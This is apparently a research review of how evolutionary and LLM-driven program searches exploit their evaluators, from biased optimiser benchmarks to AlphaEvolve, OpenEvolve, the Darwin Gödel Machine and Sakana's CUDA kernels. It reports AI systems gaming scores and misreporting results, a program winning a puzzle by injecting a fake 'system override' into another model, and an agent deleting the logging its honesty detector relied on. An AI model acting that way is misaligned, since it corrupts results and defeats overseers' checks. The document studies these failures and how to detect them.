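The rise after 2012 is what we would expect if journals select papers on benchmark results. A method that solves most of the standard functions almost exactly looks like a clear advance and makes an unbiased method with ordinary errors look like a failure. This can happen without anyone intending it. The paper that introduced the Runge Kutta optimiser criticised other methods for biased testing on easy problems, so its authors probably didn't know that their own testing was biased.

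Later designers may also have borrowed rules from earlier biased methods. The first biased method in Kůdela's sample, teaching-learning-based optimisation, dates from 2012, and the grey wolf optimiser from 2014. Both have thousands of citations and many published variants. Most designers of biased methods produced only one or two, but one group of researchers produced 20 of the 47. The counts by year don't show whether designers borrowed these rules or discovered the same flaw independently.

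Selection by journals is also much harder to correct than selection by a program. When the GenProg researchers added a sixth test for the web server, they could rerun the search and get a better patch. A published algorithm stays in the literature, and other people keep comparing new methods with it. Other researchers exposed the grey wolf optimiser's defect in 2019, but according to Kůdela, the optimiser was still appearing in comparisons years later, even on functions that favour it. Beating it on those functions may only show that the newer method has a stronger pull towards the centre.

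### Benchmarks that are harder to exploit

Better benchmarks predate most of the biased methods. The competitions at the field's two main conferences provide their own sets of functions, one of which dates from 2005. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) recommends shifting functions whose optimum is at the centre, and notes that many papers use benchmarks their authors put together themselves.

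Newer sets also rotate many of their functions. A long, narrow valley parallel to one axis is easy for a method that adjusts one coordinate at a time. After a 45-degree rotation, the method has to change two coordinates together to follow the valley. Ideally an algorithm performs equally well either way, as the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy does. Rotation can reveal a dependence on the axes that shifting would not, because shifting leaves the valley's direction unchanged.

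Another approach tests for bias without assuming which part of the search space an algorithm favours. *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* (2014) uses a test function that assigns scores at random, regardless of position. An unbiased algorithm should be equally likely to end up anywhere in the space, so if its final positions over many runs cluster at the centre, edges or corners, the algorithm must be causing the pattern. This test can reveal a bias, but it doesn't measure how much that bias affects results on a real problem.

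In Kůdela's test, a fixed shift moves the optimum of the sum of squares from 0 to −20 in every coordinate. This is still well inside the middle half of the space, so a method that merely concentrated its search there might pass. If every researcher used the same shift, designers could also end up favouring rules that suit the new location, just as Ofria's organisms adapted to a test that always supplied the same inputs. Drawing a new random shift for each run would prevent a method from relying on any one location, and would take almost no extra effort.

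## What users of language-model-driven evolution report

People who run language-model-driven evolution mostly want a better packing, a mathematical construction or a faster program, and they find exploits by accident. Like the contributors of the older anecdotes, they did not decide in advance what to count. But their accounts are often more precise, because the systems store candidate programs with their scores, and several users have published the code and described how they repaired their evaluators.

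### Loopholes in mathematical evaluators

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases and matched it in 36, which leaves 8 where it fell short.

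The team also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. They mention two sources of these faults, evaluators that checked a global condition only at separate points and unreliable answers from cheap language models. They do not say how many of the 67 problems this affected, but their descriptions of individual problems explain how they tried to prevent exploits.

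An evaluator that checks a constraint only at separate points can miss violations between them. Suppose the search has to minimize the average of a function that must be zero or more everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests 101 evenly spaced points. The function −K sin²(100πx) is zero at every one of them and negative everywhere in between. Its average is −K/2, so the search can improve the score without limit by raising K. Testing 1,001 evenly spaced points would detect the violation in this function but not in −K sin²(1000πx).

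A safer evaluator also uses a limit on how steeply the function can change. If the slope never exceeds 10 and the test points are 0.01 apart, no point is more than 0.005 from a test point, so the function cannot fall more than 0.05 below a tested value. Requiring at least 0.05 at every test point then guarantees the condition everywhere. However, this evaluator rejects some valid functions, including any that touch zero.

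Georgiev and colleagues took similar care with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. In their three-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve proposed a path through a corridor with two turns, and the evaluator calculated the largest sofa that could follow it. If a path is a list of positions, part of the sofa might pass through a wall between one position and the next. The team therefore smoothed the paths into very small movements and rigorously verified which points stayed inside the corridor throughout. They estimate the volume of the best sofa they found at 1.84 and can guarantee at least 1.81, which is still above their estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier candidates.

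A search can also exploit rounding errors. One problem is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of the same radius can all touch one another. The evaluator measured how far the distances between their axes were from the correct value. The standard formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, which magnifies rounding errors. To prevent the search from exploiting this, the team required all the contacts to lie inside a cube 100 units wide. AlphaEvolve then found seven cylinders with a total squared error of around 10⁻²³, but with eight cylinders it could not get the error below 0.003.

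Tolerances are a particular problem when a search can approximately satisfy a condition by making a shape degenerate. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. In a counterexample, every vertex would have four others at the same distance. A search can come close by placing twelve vertices in three tight groups of four, one at each corner of an equilateral triangle. Each vertex is then almost equally far from all four vertices in another group. If each group is a millionth of the triangle's side across, those distances agree to within about a millionth of the side, and a checker with that tolerance would accept the polygon as a counterexample.

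Georgiev and colleagues measured each polygon's error as a ratio, where 1 means that the distances matched exactly. They scaled every polygon to the same overall width and divided its error by the square of its shortest side. For the three tight groups, whose shortest side is a millionth, this turns an almost perfect 1 into about a trillion. A regular twelve-sided polygon, whose points are evenly spaced, gets about 16. The team writes that this rule prevented naive attempts to cheat by moving points very close together or very far apart. They don't say whether any run had tried this before they added the rule. With the rule in place, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three others at the same distance, but none in which every vertex had four.

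Exact arithmetic removes the tolerance, but it can also exclude legitimate candidates. In a problem about how often a set of points can lie on a set of lines, it is impossible to tell with rounded numbers whether a point is on a line or only very near it. The team restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts, which made the check exact. Some arrangements cannot meet these restrictions, so the search could no longer find them.

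Another of their scores gives partial credit without letting an invalid answer outscore a valid one. The problem was to choose as many whole numbers up to N as possible so that every pair met a certain condition. The score was the fraction of the N numbers chosen, minus 1 for every pair that broke the condition. The fraction cannot exceed 1, so one bad pair brings the score to zero or below, and only valid sets score above zero. The search can still compare invalid sets by their number of bad pairs.

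One disappointing result came from overfitting rather than an exploit. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team asked for a program that worked on a square grid of any size, but tested the programs only on sizes that were perfect squares, such as 25 and 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that gave the optimal tiling for all of those sizes, but one of them was optimal for only some of the other sizes. The team could predict the overfitting because they had chosen the test sizes.

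Mathematicians can often check the final object independently of the search that found it. A set of points or a polygon is a list of numbers, which someone else can test with a different program. Terence Tao, one of the four authors, wrote a blog post about the work, *math discovery at scale* (2025), which links to a repository with the prompts and the evolution of the outputs. Independent checks make a false record less likely to go undetected, but they do not recover the computing time that a search spends on an exploit.

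### Programs that tricked other language models

Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve evolve programs that could call a language model, and the cheap models caused trouble. In one game, the program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 units for each correct answer and paid 1 unit each time it evaluated the function at a point. For 10 units, it could ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function, or ask any question of another model that did not. The game ended after five wrong answers.

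The early programs played as intended, querying the oracle about whether the function was periodic or a polynomial. To prevent overfitting, the team scored every program on about a hundred functions. This took hundreds of calls per program, so they could afford only extremely cheap models. They had instructed the oracle never to reveal the function, but with the right wording, its reply would sometimes repeat the question with the formula filled in, for instance by stating that it was easy to decide whether 1/(x + 6) was periodic. A program that triggered such a reply got a 1,000-unit answer for 10 units. After a while, the best programs differed mainly in how quickly they could get the oracle to reveal the formula.

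The team then accepted only "yes" or "no" from the oracle and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped the oracle from revealing formulas, but its answers were often wrong, especially for complicated functions. Programs that called models still did better than programs that could only evaluate points, though less reliably than the team had hoped.

The second test was a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. The program could ask two yes-or-no questions before it opened a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

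Within minutes, the search found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. It asks a guard what the guard would answer to a question, so a liar has to lie about a lie and reveals the truth. But the cheap models often made mistakes on such questions, and the strategy averaged only $83. The next programs kept changing the wording.

| What the program did | Average winnings |
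|---|---|
| Open a door at random | $70 |
| Ask what the guard would answer | $83 |
| Ask the same thing in clearer words | $93 to $94 |
| Request an "objective fact-check" | $96 |
| Tell the guard to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
| Claim a system error that requires a truthful answer | $103 |
| Claim a system override that suspends the guard's role | $110 |

In most of the exploits described so far, the evaluator overrated a bad candidate, but here it also underrated a good one. The correct strategy lost $27 because of the guards' mistakes, and clearer wording recovered less than half of that. The winning program would fail against guards who followed the rules, because the liar would keep lying.

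AlphaEvolve's language model also wrote out the plan. Its notes recommended prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input to override its instructions, and included the line "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". Mutations in older systems came with no such explanation. A model's notes may not give the real reason for an edit, but a person or program searching them for phrases like this could have found the exploit before it reached a perfect score.

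### Perfect scores on a weak test suite

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes about eleven AlphaEvolve experiments, each lasting between three hours and two days, on a problem in algebraic geometry. The solutions of polynomial equations can form shapes with singular points, such as the place where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians try to remove these points by repeating an operation called a blow-up. They prove that the process ends by using a ranking function, which assigns each state a rank that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. They have such functions for ordinary numbers, but in number systems where adding 1 to itself p times gives zero, for some prime p, the usual measures can stall or rise for a while, and nobody has a general replacement.

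Bérczi built a simplified simulator of the process, described each state with 26 numbers, and used AlphaEvolve to evolve a ranking function of those numbers. The evaluator simulated up to 30 blow-ups per test case and counted a violation if five steps passed without a new best rank.

In the first few runs, some functions exploited the test by using signals that depended on time, such as the number of "exceptional divisors" (components that the blow-ups add) created so far. If this number rises by one at every step, a function that returns 1,000 minus the number falls at every step, so it passes the test on any singularity, even one that never gets simpler.

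Bérczi then restricted the function to features of the current state and had the evaluator call it twice on the same input to check that the answers agreed. This check catches a function that counts its own calls, but not one that reads a counter from its inputs. His later functions still use the total weight of the exceptional divisors, which grows when the blow-ups repeat in the same direction, and the fourth of their five components improves as that total grows. Bérczi has a good reason to include the total, since real resolution methods also record past blow-ups this way, and the fourth component matters only when the first three are tied. It is still hard to say exactly where a legitimate feature ends and a step counter begins, and the score cannot be used to decide.

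The first function to pass all 71 cases in a test suite had a different weakness. Its ranks were real numbers, which can keep decreasing forever, as in 1, ½, ¼ and so on. A perfect score over 30 steps therefore did not show that the process would stop. Bérczi had the next search produce ranks made of whole numbers, and after 24 hours the resulting function also passed all 71 cases.

With the help of GPT 5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, he then found a counterexample, the shape defined by z³ + x¹² + y⁶ + w⁹y⁴ + x⁹y⁸w¹⁰ = 0. The function ranks a state by five numbers and compares them in order, as a dictionary compares the letters of words. After a few blow-ups, the best rank was (3, 915, 522, 5000, 220), and five more steps brought no improvement. By step 9 the rank was (3, 999, 511, 4770, 210). The last three numbers had improved, but the second, which takes precedence over them, had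 worsened.

Bérczi added the counterexample and other difficult cases to bring the suite to 100, and about four hours later the search had a function that passed them all. The search had again used these cases for selection, and he presents the function's wider validity only as a conjecture. A perfect score also means less when the suite is narrow. His first benchmark mixed several primes, dimensions and types of singularity, and the best function solved only 14 of its cases, while the later suites covered one prime and one dimension.

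Whenever a function passed too easily, he added harder test cases. He also recorded how the ranks changed over time, which helped him recognise perfect scores that came from a weak test suite or a fault in the scoring. The time-dependent signals and the counterexample needed different remedies, because a step counter passes no matter how many test cases he adds.

### Eleven mathematicians and a critique agent

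*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studies how mathematicians use AlphaEvolve and lists Bérczi's paper among the study's outcomes. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, gave 11 senior academics access for three months. Each participant had a 45-minute introduction, then worked on problems they chose and could ask the developers for help in a shared channel. After three or four weeks, the researchers interviewed each participant for 45 to 60 minutes. Two researchers then separately sorted the interviews and messages into themes and compared their results. The team also logged more than 2,300 experiments, about 210 per participant.

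They call exploits "a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve experiments" but do not say how frequent. Somebody could have audited the evaluators and candidate programs in the logs to find out.

One participant reported that the search "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". These programs are written in Python, where an evaluator normally gets the length of a list by calling a method that belongs to the list. A program can define its own type of list with a different method. If the goal is to place as many points as possible, for instance, the program might return a list of 12 points whose length method returns 1,000, and an evaluator that relied on this method would count 1,000 points. The evaluator could avoid the problem by copying the entries into an ordinary list and counting those. Random mutation would be very unlikely to assemble the necessary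 code, but language models are trained on many programs that define their own types.

The developers had already seen many such exploits during nine months of internal testing, and they collected the common patterns in a prompt for a "critique agent", a language model that examines a new experiment before it starts. The user describes the problem, an assistant writes the starting program and the evaluator, and the user runs a short local test of both. The critique agent then describes the set-up in plain language and points out flaws that a search might exploit. A full run can take days and thousands of calls to a language model, so finding a flaw at this stage saves a lot of money.

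Bäuerle and colleagues found the critique agent effective at catching common exploits in advance, but new ones still often appeared during a search. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The researchers do not report how many exploits the agent caught or missed, and no participants worked without it for comparison. They also acknowledge that many of their tools were first attempts based on a single prompt, with limited evidence that they work.

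Participants mostly dealt with exploits by trial and error. They did short runs, looked at the results and changed the evaluator before committing to runs of several days. They seldom read the evolved programs, which could be over 1,000 lines long, and instead looked at the score curve, the constructions and pictures of the constructions. A picture will show that a search has put all its points in one corner, but not that two circles overlap by a billionth.

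One participant wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat slices in higher dimensions) as possible. Counting the hyperplanes gave the search no gradual improvement to follow, so the participant asked about partial credit, but warned that cutting 99% of the edges was a very different problem from cutting all of them. A member of the development team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but complete ones would still score higher. Other users added a second score as a cross-check, such as the best result with no violations.

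The assistant made it much easier to start an experiment. A participant who does little programming said that without it they "would have never really gotten anywhere". But a language model then writes the evaluator, and the person responsible for noticing a loophole may not be able to read the code. The participants could also repeat experiments without strict limits on cost. Someone who can afford only one long run will have fewer chances to discover that the evaluator is faulty.

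These accounts of AlphaEvolve are not independent. Adam Zsolt Wagner co-wrote both the study of 67 problems and the user study, and he was Bérczi's main contact at Google DeepMind. The accounts may therefore reflect the same advice and ideas about what counts as cheating. But the developers of a commercial product have little to gain from exaggerating how often it exploits its evaluators.

### A cache policy that discarded nothing

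Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used the open-source system OpenEvolve to search for eviction policies, which determine which tokens (words or parts of words) to discard from a language model's cache. The cache stores intermediate results for every token the model reads, and for long texts it can need more memory than the model itself. The fitness function was the model's accuracy on a benchmark of long texts after the policy had removed most of the cache.

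Each candidate program scored the tokens and returned a list of those to keep. The evaluator did not check how long the list was. If the policy could keep two tokens out of five, for example, the original code rearranged all five so that the best two came last, then returned only those two. In two of four runs, the language model deleted the five characters that selected the end of the list, so the code returned every token.

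Both runs had a reported score of 95.6, while a model with its full cache scored 95.7. Poudel and colleagues found it suspicious that a policy could discard 88% of the cache with almost no drop in score, and inspected which tokens it kept. With the five characters restored, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The team's own best policy scored 84.6.

The difference between 68.2 and 27.0 had been hidden because the order in which a policy ranks tokens has no effect when it keeps all of them. Selection then cannot favor a decent ranking over a useless one, and further mutations can damage the ranking without lowering the score. The error was also large enough to notice easily. A mutation that kept 20% of the tokens instead of the permitted 12% might have passed for progress.

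The second failure happened in a longer run. Poudel and colleagues had used comments to mark the part of the program that the language model was supposed to change, and the code that selected the tokens was outside it. They started three runs of 1,500 rounds, but only one finished. At round 1,073, its best program scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the team's best policy under the same conditions. At round 1,264, another program took the lead with 95.6. The language model had rewritten the selection code, which was supposed to be locked, and the program again returned every token.

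OpenEvolve uses markers like AlphaEvolve's, but the part that applied the edits did not enforce them and the standard prompt did not mention them, so the language model was not disobeying an instruction when it edited code outside them. Earlier in the same run, another edit outside the marked block had reduced a data structure from 22 fields to 5, which looks more like an accident than an exploit. A check on the number of tokens would have stopped the programs in both failures, whichever part of the code had changed. Poudel and colleagues have since added this check, and they also propose rejecting edits outside the markers.

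They suggest that a model that can reason would be more likely to stay within a boundary that the software does not enforce. They did not test this. The guard puzzle casts some doubt on it, because the language model there reasoned its way to an attack on the set-up. In the cache runs, by contrast, the exploit was a small deletion that a careless programmer could have made.

Because of the exploit, the search also failed to keep a promising legitimate program from round 1,073. That program used the same three signals as the team's best policy, with different weights, and the search had found them independently. Poudel and colleagues still reported this program as the result of the run. Their choice was reasonable because the later score was false, but they made it after the fact. They acknowledge that one completed run cannot show whether a search would find such a policy reliably or was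 just lucky.

### An agent that removed its detector's evidence

In the cache runs, the language model was not supposed to touch the code that enforced the rules. Some systems, though, are meant to rewrite almost all of their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name, evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run code. Each agent can modify its own program to produce a new agent. Jeff Clune, who helped to organise the collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, co-wrote the paper.

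In a side experiment, the researchers tried to make the agents more honest about their tool use. Language models sometimes claim to have used a tool, for example to run tests, when they have not. The researchers scored agents on how well they avoided such false claims on three tasks, with a maximum score of 2.0, and ran the system for 150 iterations.

One agent scored 1.67 without an exploit. Another scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the logging that the detector used to find false claims, so its score no longer showed whether it had stopped making them. The GenProg patch that deleted the file of expected output was a similar exploit.

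If 2.0 is the average over the three tasks, the two agents differ by one point out of six. That difference could easily be luck, but selection would still favor the agent that had disabled the detector.

The researchers also hid the checking functions from the agents, which made such hacking less frequent but did not prevent it. This is probably because the agents could still edit the code that produced the log, and a change to that code could defeat the detector even if the agent had never seen how it worked. The perfect score and the 1.67 come from one run, so they can't be used to estimate how often a self-modifying agent would do this. A detector that kept its own record of tool calls, outside the agent's code, would have blocked this particular exploit.

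## Audits that count exploits in evolved programs

The people who ran AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve reported the exploits they happened to notice. An auditor applies a single check to the results of many runs and counts the results that fail.

### What an auditor can count

Suppose a researcher makes ten runs of 200 candidates each. One run produces 60 variants of an exploit, and the other nine produce none. Exploits make up 60 of the 2,000 candidates, or 3%, but an exploit has the top score in 10% of the runs. If the exploit scores 500 and the best program that isn't an exploit scores 105, the audited score is 79% lower than the raw score.

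The share of candidates is a poor measure of how easily the search finds an exploit, because it depends heavily on how far takeover had gone when the run stopped. The share of runs matters most to someone who can make only one run, but it understates the risk for anyone who makes many and keeps the best. If an exploit wins one run in 40 and outscores every legitimate program, the best of 40 runs has about a 64% chance of being an exploit. The drop in score matters most to readers of published records, because researchers tend to publish their best run.

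An auditor can also compare programs' scores on the visible tests, which guided selection, with their scores on held-out tests, as Smith and colleagues did for GenProg. The auditor then doesn't have to decide which programs cheated. But overfitting and luck also widen the gap between the two scores, and an exploit that works equally well on the held-out tests leaves no gap.

### Scorers that accepted unfinished work

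Oved and colleagues compared 600 evolutionary runs with independent sampling and also audited the programs. Three of their five tasks came from computer systems: scheduling requests to a language model (PRISM), sending data cheaply across cloud networks (Cloudcast), and ordering 300 database transactions. The other two were circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Three evolutionary methods, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, each made 40 runs of 200 rounds on every task, using GPT-5 mini to write the programs. For comparison, the same model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the description alone.

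For transaction scheduling and Cloudcast, the logs recorded each program's score but not whether it had completed the whole task. So the researchers re-ran programs and checked their output, such as how many of the 300 transactions a schedule contained. They went through each search run in order and re-ran a program only if its score beat the best score that had already passed the check. This took about six re-runs per search run instead of 200. They applied the same check to the independent samples.

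| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check | Effect of the audit on evolution's score relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 | 5.06 → 1.02 for AdaEvolve |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Under 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | A false price | 2 of 113 | 1.08 → 1.05 for EvoX |
| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | None, because the researchers excluded these programs from the start |
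| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The two geometry scorers checked the output themselves, and the audit found no exploits of either one.

In transaction scheduling, the top program scored 21,277 but scheduled only three transactions, while complete schedules reached about 4,400. Presumably it scored well because a nearly empty schedule finishes early. Only 3 of 120 runs ended with such a program, but they changed how the methods ranked. Before the audit, AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as much as independent sampling, OpenEvolve 1.14 times and EvoX 1.04 times. After the audit, AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve fell to 1.02, and EvoX, whose winning programs had all scheduled every transaction, moved from last of the three to a marginal lead.

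In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs were all the same exploit, and over a third of the candidates had its score. The tournament calculation predicts this kind of takeover. Three runs had nothing but the exploit in the upper part of their archives, so the researchers left them out of the audited comparison. Excluding them makes evolution look slightly better than it was, since those runs produced little of use.

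The share of runs that end in an exploit and the drop in score can diverge, as they do in PRISM. Nearly one run in five ended with a server that ignored almost all its requests, but the logs already recorded the success rate, so these programs were easy to remove. Without that filter, choosing the best of many runs would have selected one of these programs under all three methods.

### Why running a program again may not expose it

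Cloudcast's false prices were harder to find. A plan included its own copy of the network links and their prices, and the scorer calculated the plan's cost from that copy instead of from the network supplied with the task. Suppose a plan sends 100 gigabytes over a link that costs 9 cents per gigabyte, but lists the price as 1 cent. The scorer then calculates a cost of $1 instead of $9. The plan also passes a coverage check, because all the data arrive.

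Running the program again produces the same plan and the same charge of $1, because every run repeats the faulty calculation. Oved and colleagues could detect the fault only by comparing the links in the plan with the original network. Repetition helps when a score depended on something temporary, such as lucky timing or a file that another candidate had deleted. It can also recover an output that nobody saved. In transaction scheduling, though, counting the transactions exposed the exploit, and repeating the old scoring method would have confirmed that score.

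They recommend storing one number per candidate during the run to show how much of the task it covered. This would have made their re-runs unnecessary for programs that skip part of the task, but it would not have caught a plan with false prices.

### What remained of evolution's lead

In 12 of the 15 pairs of task and method, evolution's audited lead over sampling at equal budgets was 5% or less, and in one of those 12 sampling was slightly ahead. The three larger leads were all on the Heilbronn problem, where revising an existing program kept producing better results.

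The audit changed the average more than equalising budgets did, although the paper's title is about budgets. By the published ratios, evolution's average lead at equal budgets was about 35% before the audit and 7% after it, and only 9 of the 15 pairs were within 5% beforehand. Equalising the budgets of the audited results lowers the average lead only from 9% to 7%. Almost all of the audit's effect comes from AdaEvolve's transaction schedules, so a different set of tasks could easily have given a much smaller correction.

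The comparison also stops when the independent samples run out, at between 28 and 48 million tokens. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, so its lead might be larger in longer runs. The result depends on the model, too. When the researchers repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by 30% on average, and none of the nine pairs was within 5%. That audit found three winning Cloudcast plans with false prices but no incomplete transaction schedules among 118 winners.

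### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels, small programs that carry out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Language models first translate the operation from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its processors, and then propose faster versions, four at a time. The evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and times it. The next prompt includes up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest.

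*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those 186 and more than 50 times for some operations. Sakana AI's announcement claimed 10 to 100 times for common operations. The researchers had looked for exploits. According to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, they had thrown out some early results because kernels reused the answers from an earlier PyTorch run.

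Such reuse is possible because the evaluator needs PyTorch's answer for the comparison, and that answer may stay in memory after PyTorch releases the block that held it. A kernel that requests a block of the same size and computes nothing can receive that block, with the right answer still in it, and pass the check in almost no time.

The company had also released its kernels, including more than 17,000 that it described as verified, so outsiders could test them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reported that a Twitter user examined some of them and found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI acknowledged this in its paper and credited the user, but wrote that it had happened "in a small percentage of cases". In a fuller statement, quoted by Halfacree in an update of 24 February, the company wrote "in a number of cases" and added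 that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised and promised to revise its results. According to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, the chief executive expected the real gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or at most about a doubling of speed.

In September the company's researchers published a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they excluded almost 90 tasks as contaminated. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had called about 40 KernelBench tasks problematic before the original announcement.

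The researchers excluded some tasks because their outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, so a checker that tolerates errors of that size would accept a kernel that returns only zeros. They excluded others because the output was nearly the same whatever the input. Most exclusions were for inefficient or redundant PyTorch code, which the researchers identified with the help of a language model.

Some of these faults are not exploits by the kernels. One of the paper's two examples of "cheating" multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero except along its diagonal, by an ordinary one. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, a full multiplication takes a billion individual products, but only a million of them matter. The evolved kernel correctly calculates only those million and runs 51 times as fast as the PyTorch version, which does the full multiplication. The February announcement had presented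 the same operation as one of its biggest successes, with a 57-fold speed-up. A programmer could have got much of this gain by rewriting the PyTorch code.

The other example ends with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The task applied it to lists with a single entry, whose share is always 1, so the evolved kernel skipped the computation and returned 1. It ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its output is correct for the task as written, but the kernel has no practical use.

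The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore reflects the quality of the benchmark as well as the behavior of the search. Excluding whole tasks also removes any legitimate improvements on them, so 1.49 is not strictly an audited score for the original 200 tasks. A few extreme results can greatly change such an average. If 3.13 is an arithmetic mean, the two examples alone account for almost 0.9 of it.

The new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several sets of starting values and input shapes, where KernelBench used one. It also times kernels in more than one way. Under these tests, evolved kernels still ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch when computing a network's output, but gained less on the calculations used in training. When the researchers timed kernels on input shapes not used in the search, much of the advantage disappeared on two simple operations but held up on a larger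 block from an image-recognition network. The lost gains look like overfitting, since a kernel can be correct yet fast only for the shape used to select it.

*KernelBench v0.1*, a response from the benchmark's own developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, revises the tasks and tests, lists common exploits, and explains how to judge whether a claimed speed-up makes sense. One of its examples is a program that calls ready-made high-level operations instead of containing a new kernel. Hardware limits can expose a different kind of exploit. If a kernel has to read 3 gigabytes from memory on a chip that can read 3,000 gigabytes per second, it needs at least a millisecond. A shorter measured time means that the kernel skipped some of the work or that the timer is wrong, so a reviewer can detect the problem without reading the code.

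### How well different methods detect exploits

Each of these counts depends on the auditor's ability to recognise an exploit. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared several ways of recognising exploits, but it studied coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, rather than evolved populations. The researchers gave three commercial agents, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, 154 hard problems from programming contests. An agent could work freely for ten minutes in a folder that contained the problem, a solution file, most of the tests and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten.

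On 145 ordinary problems, each agent hardcoded test answers or tampered with the tests in at most about 2% of cases. On the other nine, which had faulty tests, the agents hardcoded answers in 22 to 44% of cases. Some of these tests accepted only one of several valid answers. A legitimate solution could hardly pass the tests for some of the nine problems, so an evolutionary search on them would have had little to select except exploits.

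Held-out tests did not reliably identify exploits. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. On inspection, seven of these were exploits, three were shortcuts that worked for many inputs but not all, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more of Claude Code's shortcuts passed all the visible and held-out tests. Some exploits failed even the visible tests, so comparing results on the two sets could not reveal them. These matter less in an audit of evolved programs, because selection tends to discard candidates that fail the visible tests.

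Checking whether an agent had edited the test files was simple but not very informative. On the ordinary problems, only Gemini CLI deleted or changed these files, and its solutions were correct anyway. It usually deleted them after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In an evolutionary search, the same deletion could corrupt the scores of every later candidate, as it did with GenProg, so a designer should prevent it whatever the reason.

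The researchers also gave language models the problem and the final code, and asked whether the solution was an exploit. GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 exploits among 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, and wrongly flagged 3 other submissions. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test, which GPT-5 did not see. Several models did about equally well, and 12 exploits are too few to rank them. Missing 2 of 12 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 2% to 48%.

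Human reviewers settled the doubtful cases, but they mostly looked at submissions that an automatic method had flagged. They reviewed 27 problems this way and spot-checked some of the rest. An exploit that every automatic method missed would therefore usually have counted as honest, so the real miss rates could be higher than the reported ones.

Gabor and colleagues found the language-model judge highly effective in clear cases and saw little further benefit from held-out tests. That ranking may not hold for evolved programs, which can run to over 1,000 lines. Contest solutions are short, and the researchers note that judges have done worse in other studies, particularly on larger bodies of code. A search can also produce many different exploits. If a judge has an independent one-in-six chance of missing each exploit, it has an 84% chance of missing at least one out of ten. An auditor who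 judges only the winners of finished runs faces fewer exploits than a judge built into the search.

### Gains that vanish on held-out tasks

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports far higher rates than either EvilGenie or the token comparison. It covers three leading language models, five agent designs and thousands of runs in which an agent repeatedly revised a program. The agents saw the results of one set of evaluations, and the researchers also scored the programs on a held-out set. In 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, the visible score improved but the held-out score did not. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithmic optimisation problems, this happened in 46.8%.

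The study counts all of these as reward hacking, a broader category than "exploit" as used here. Half of the EvilGenie submissions that failed only the held-out tests were not exploits, and noisy timing can also produce a gain that does not last.

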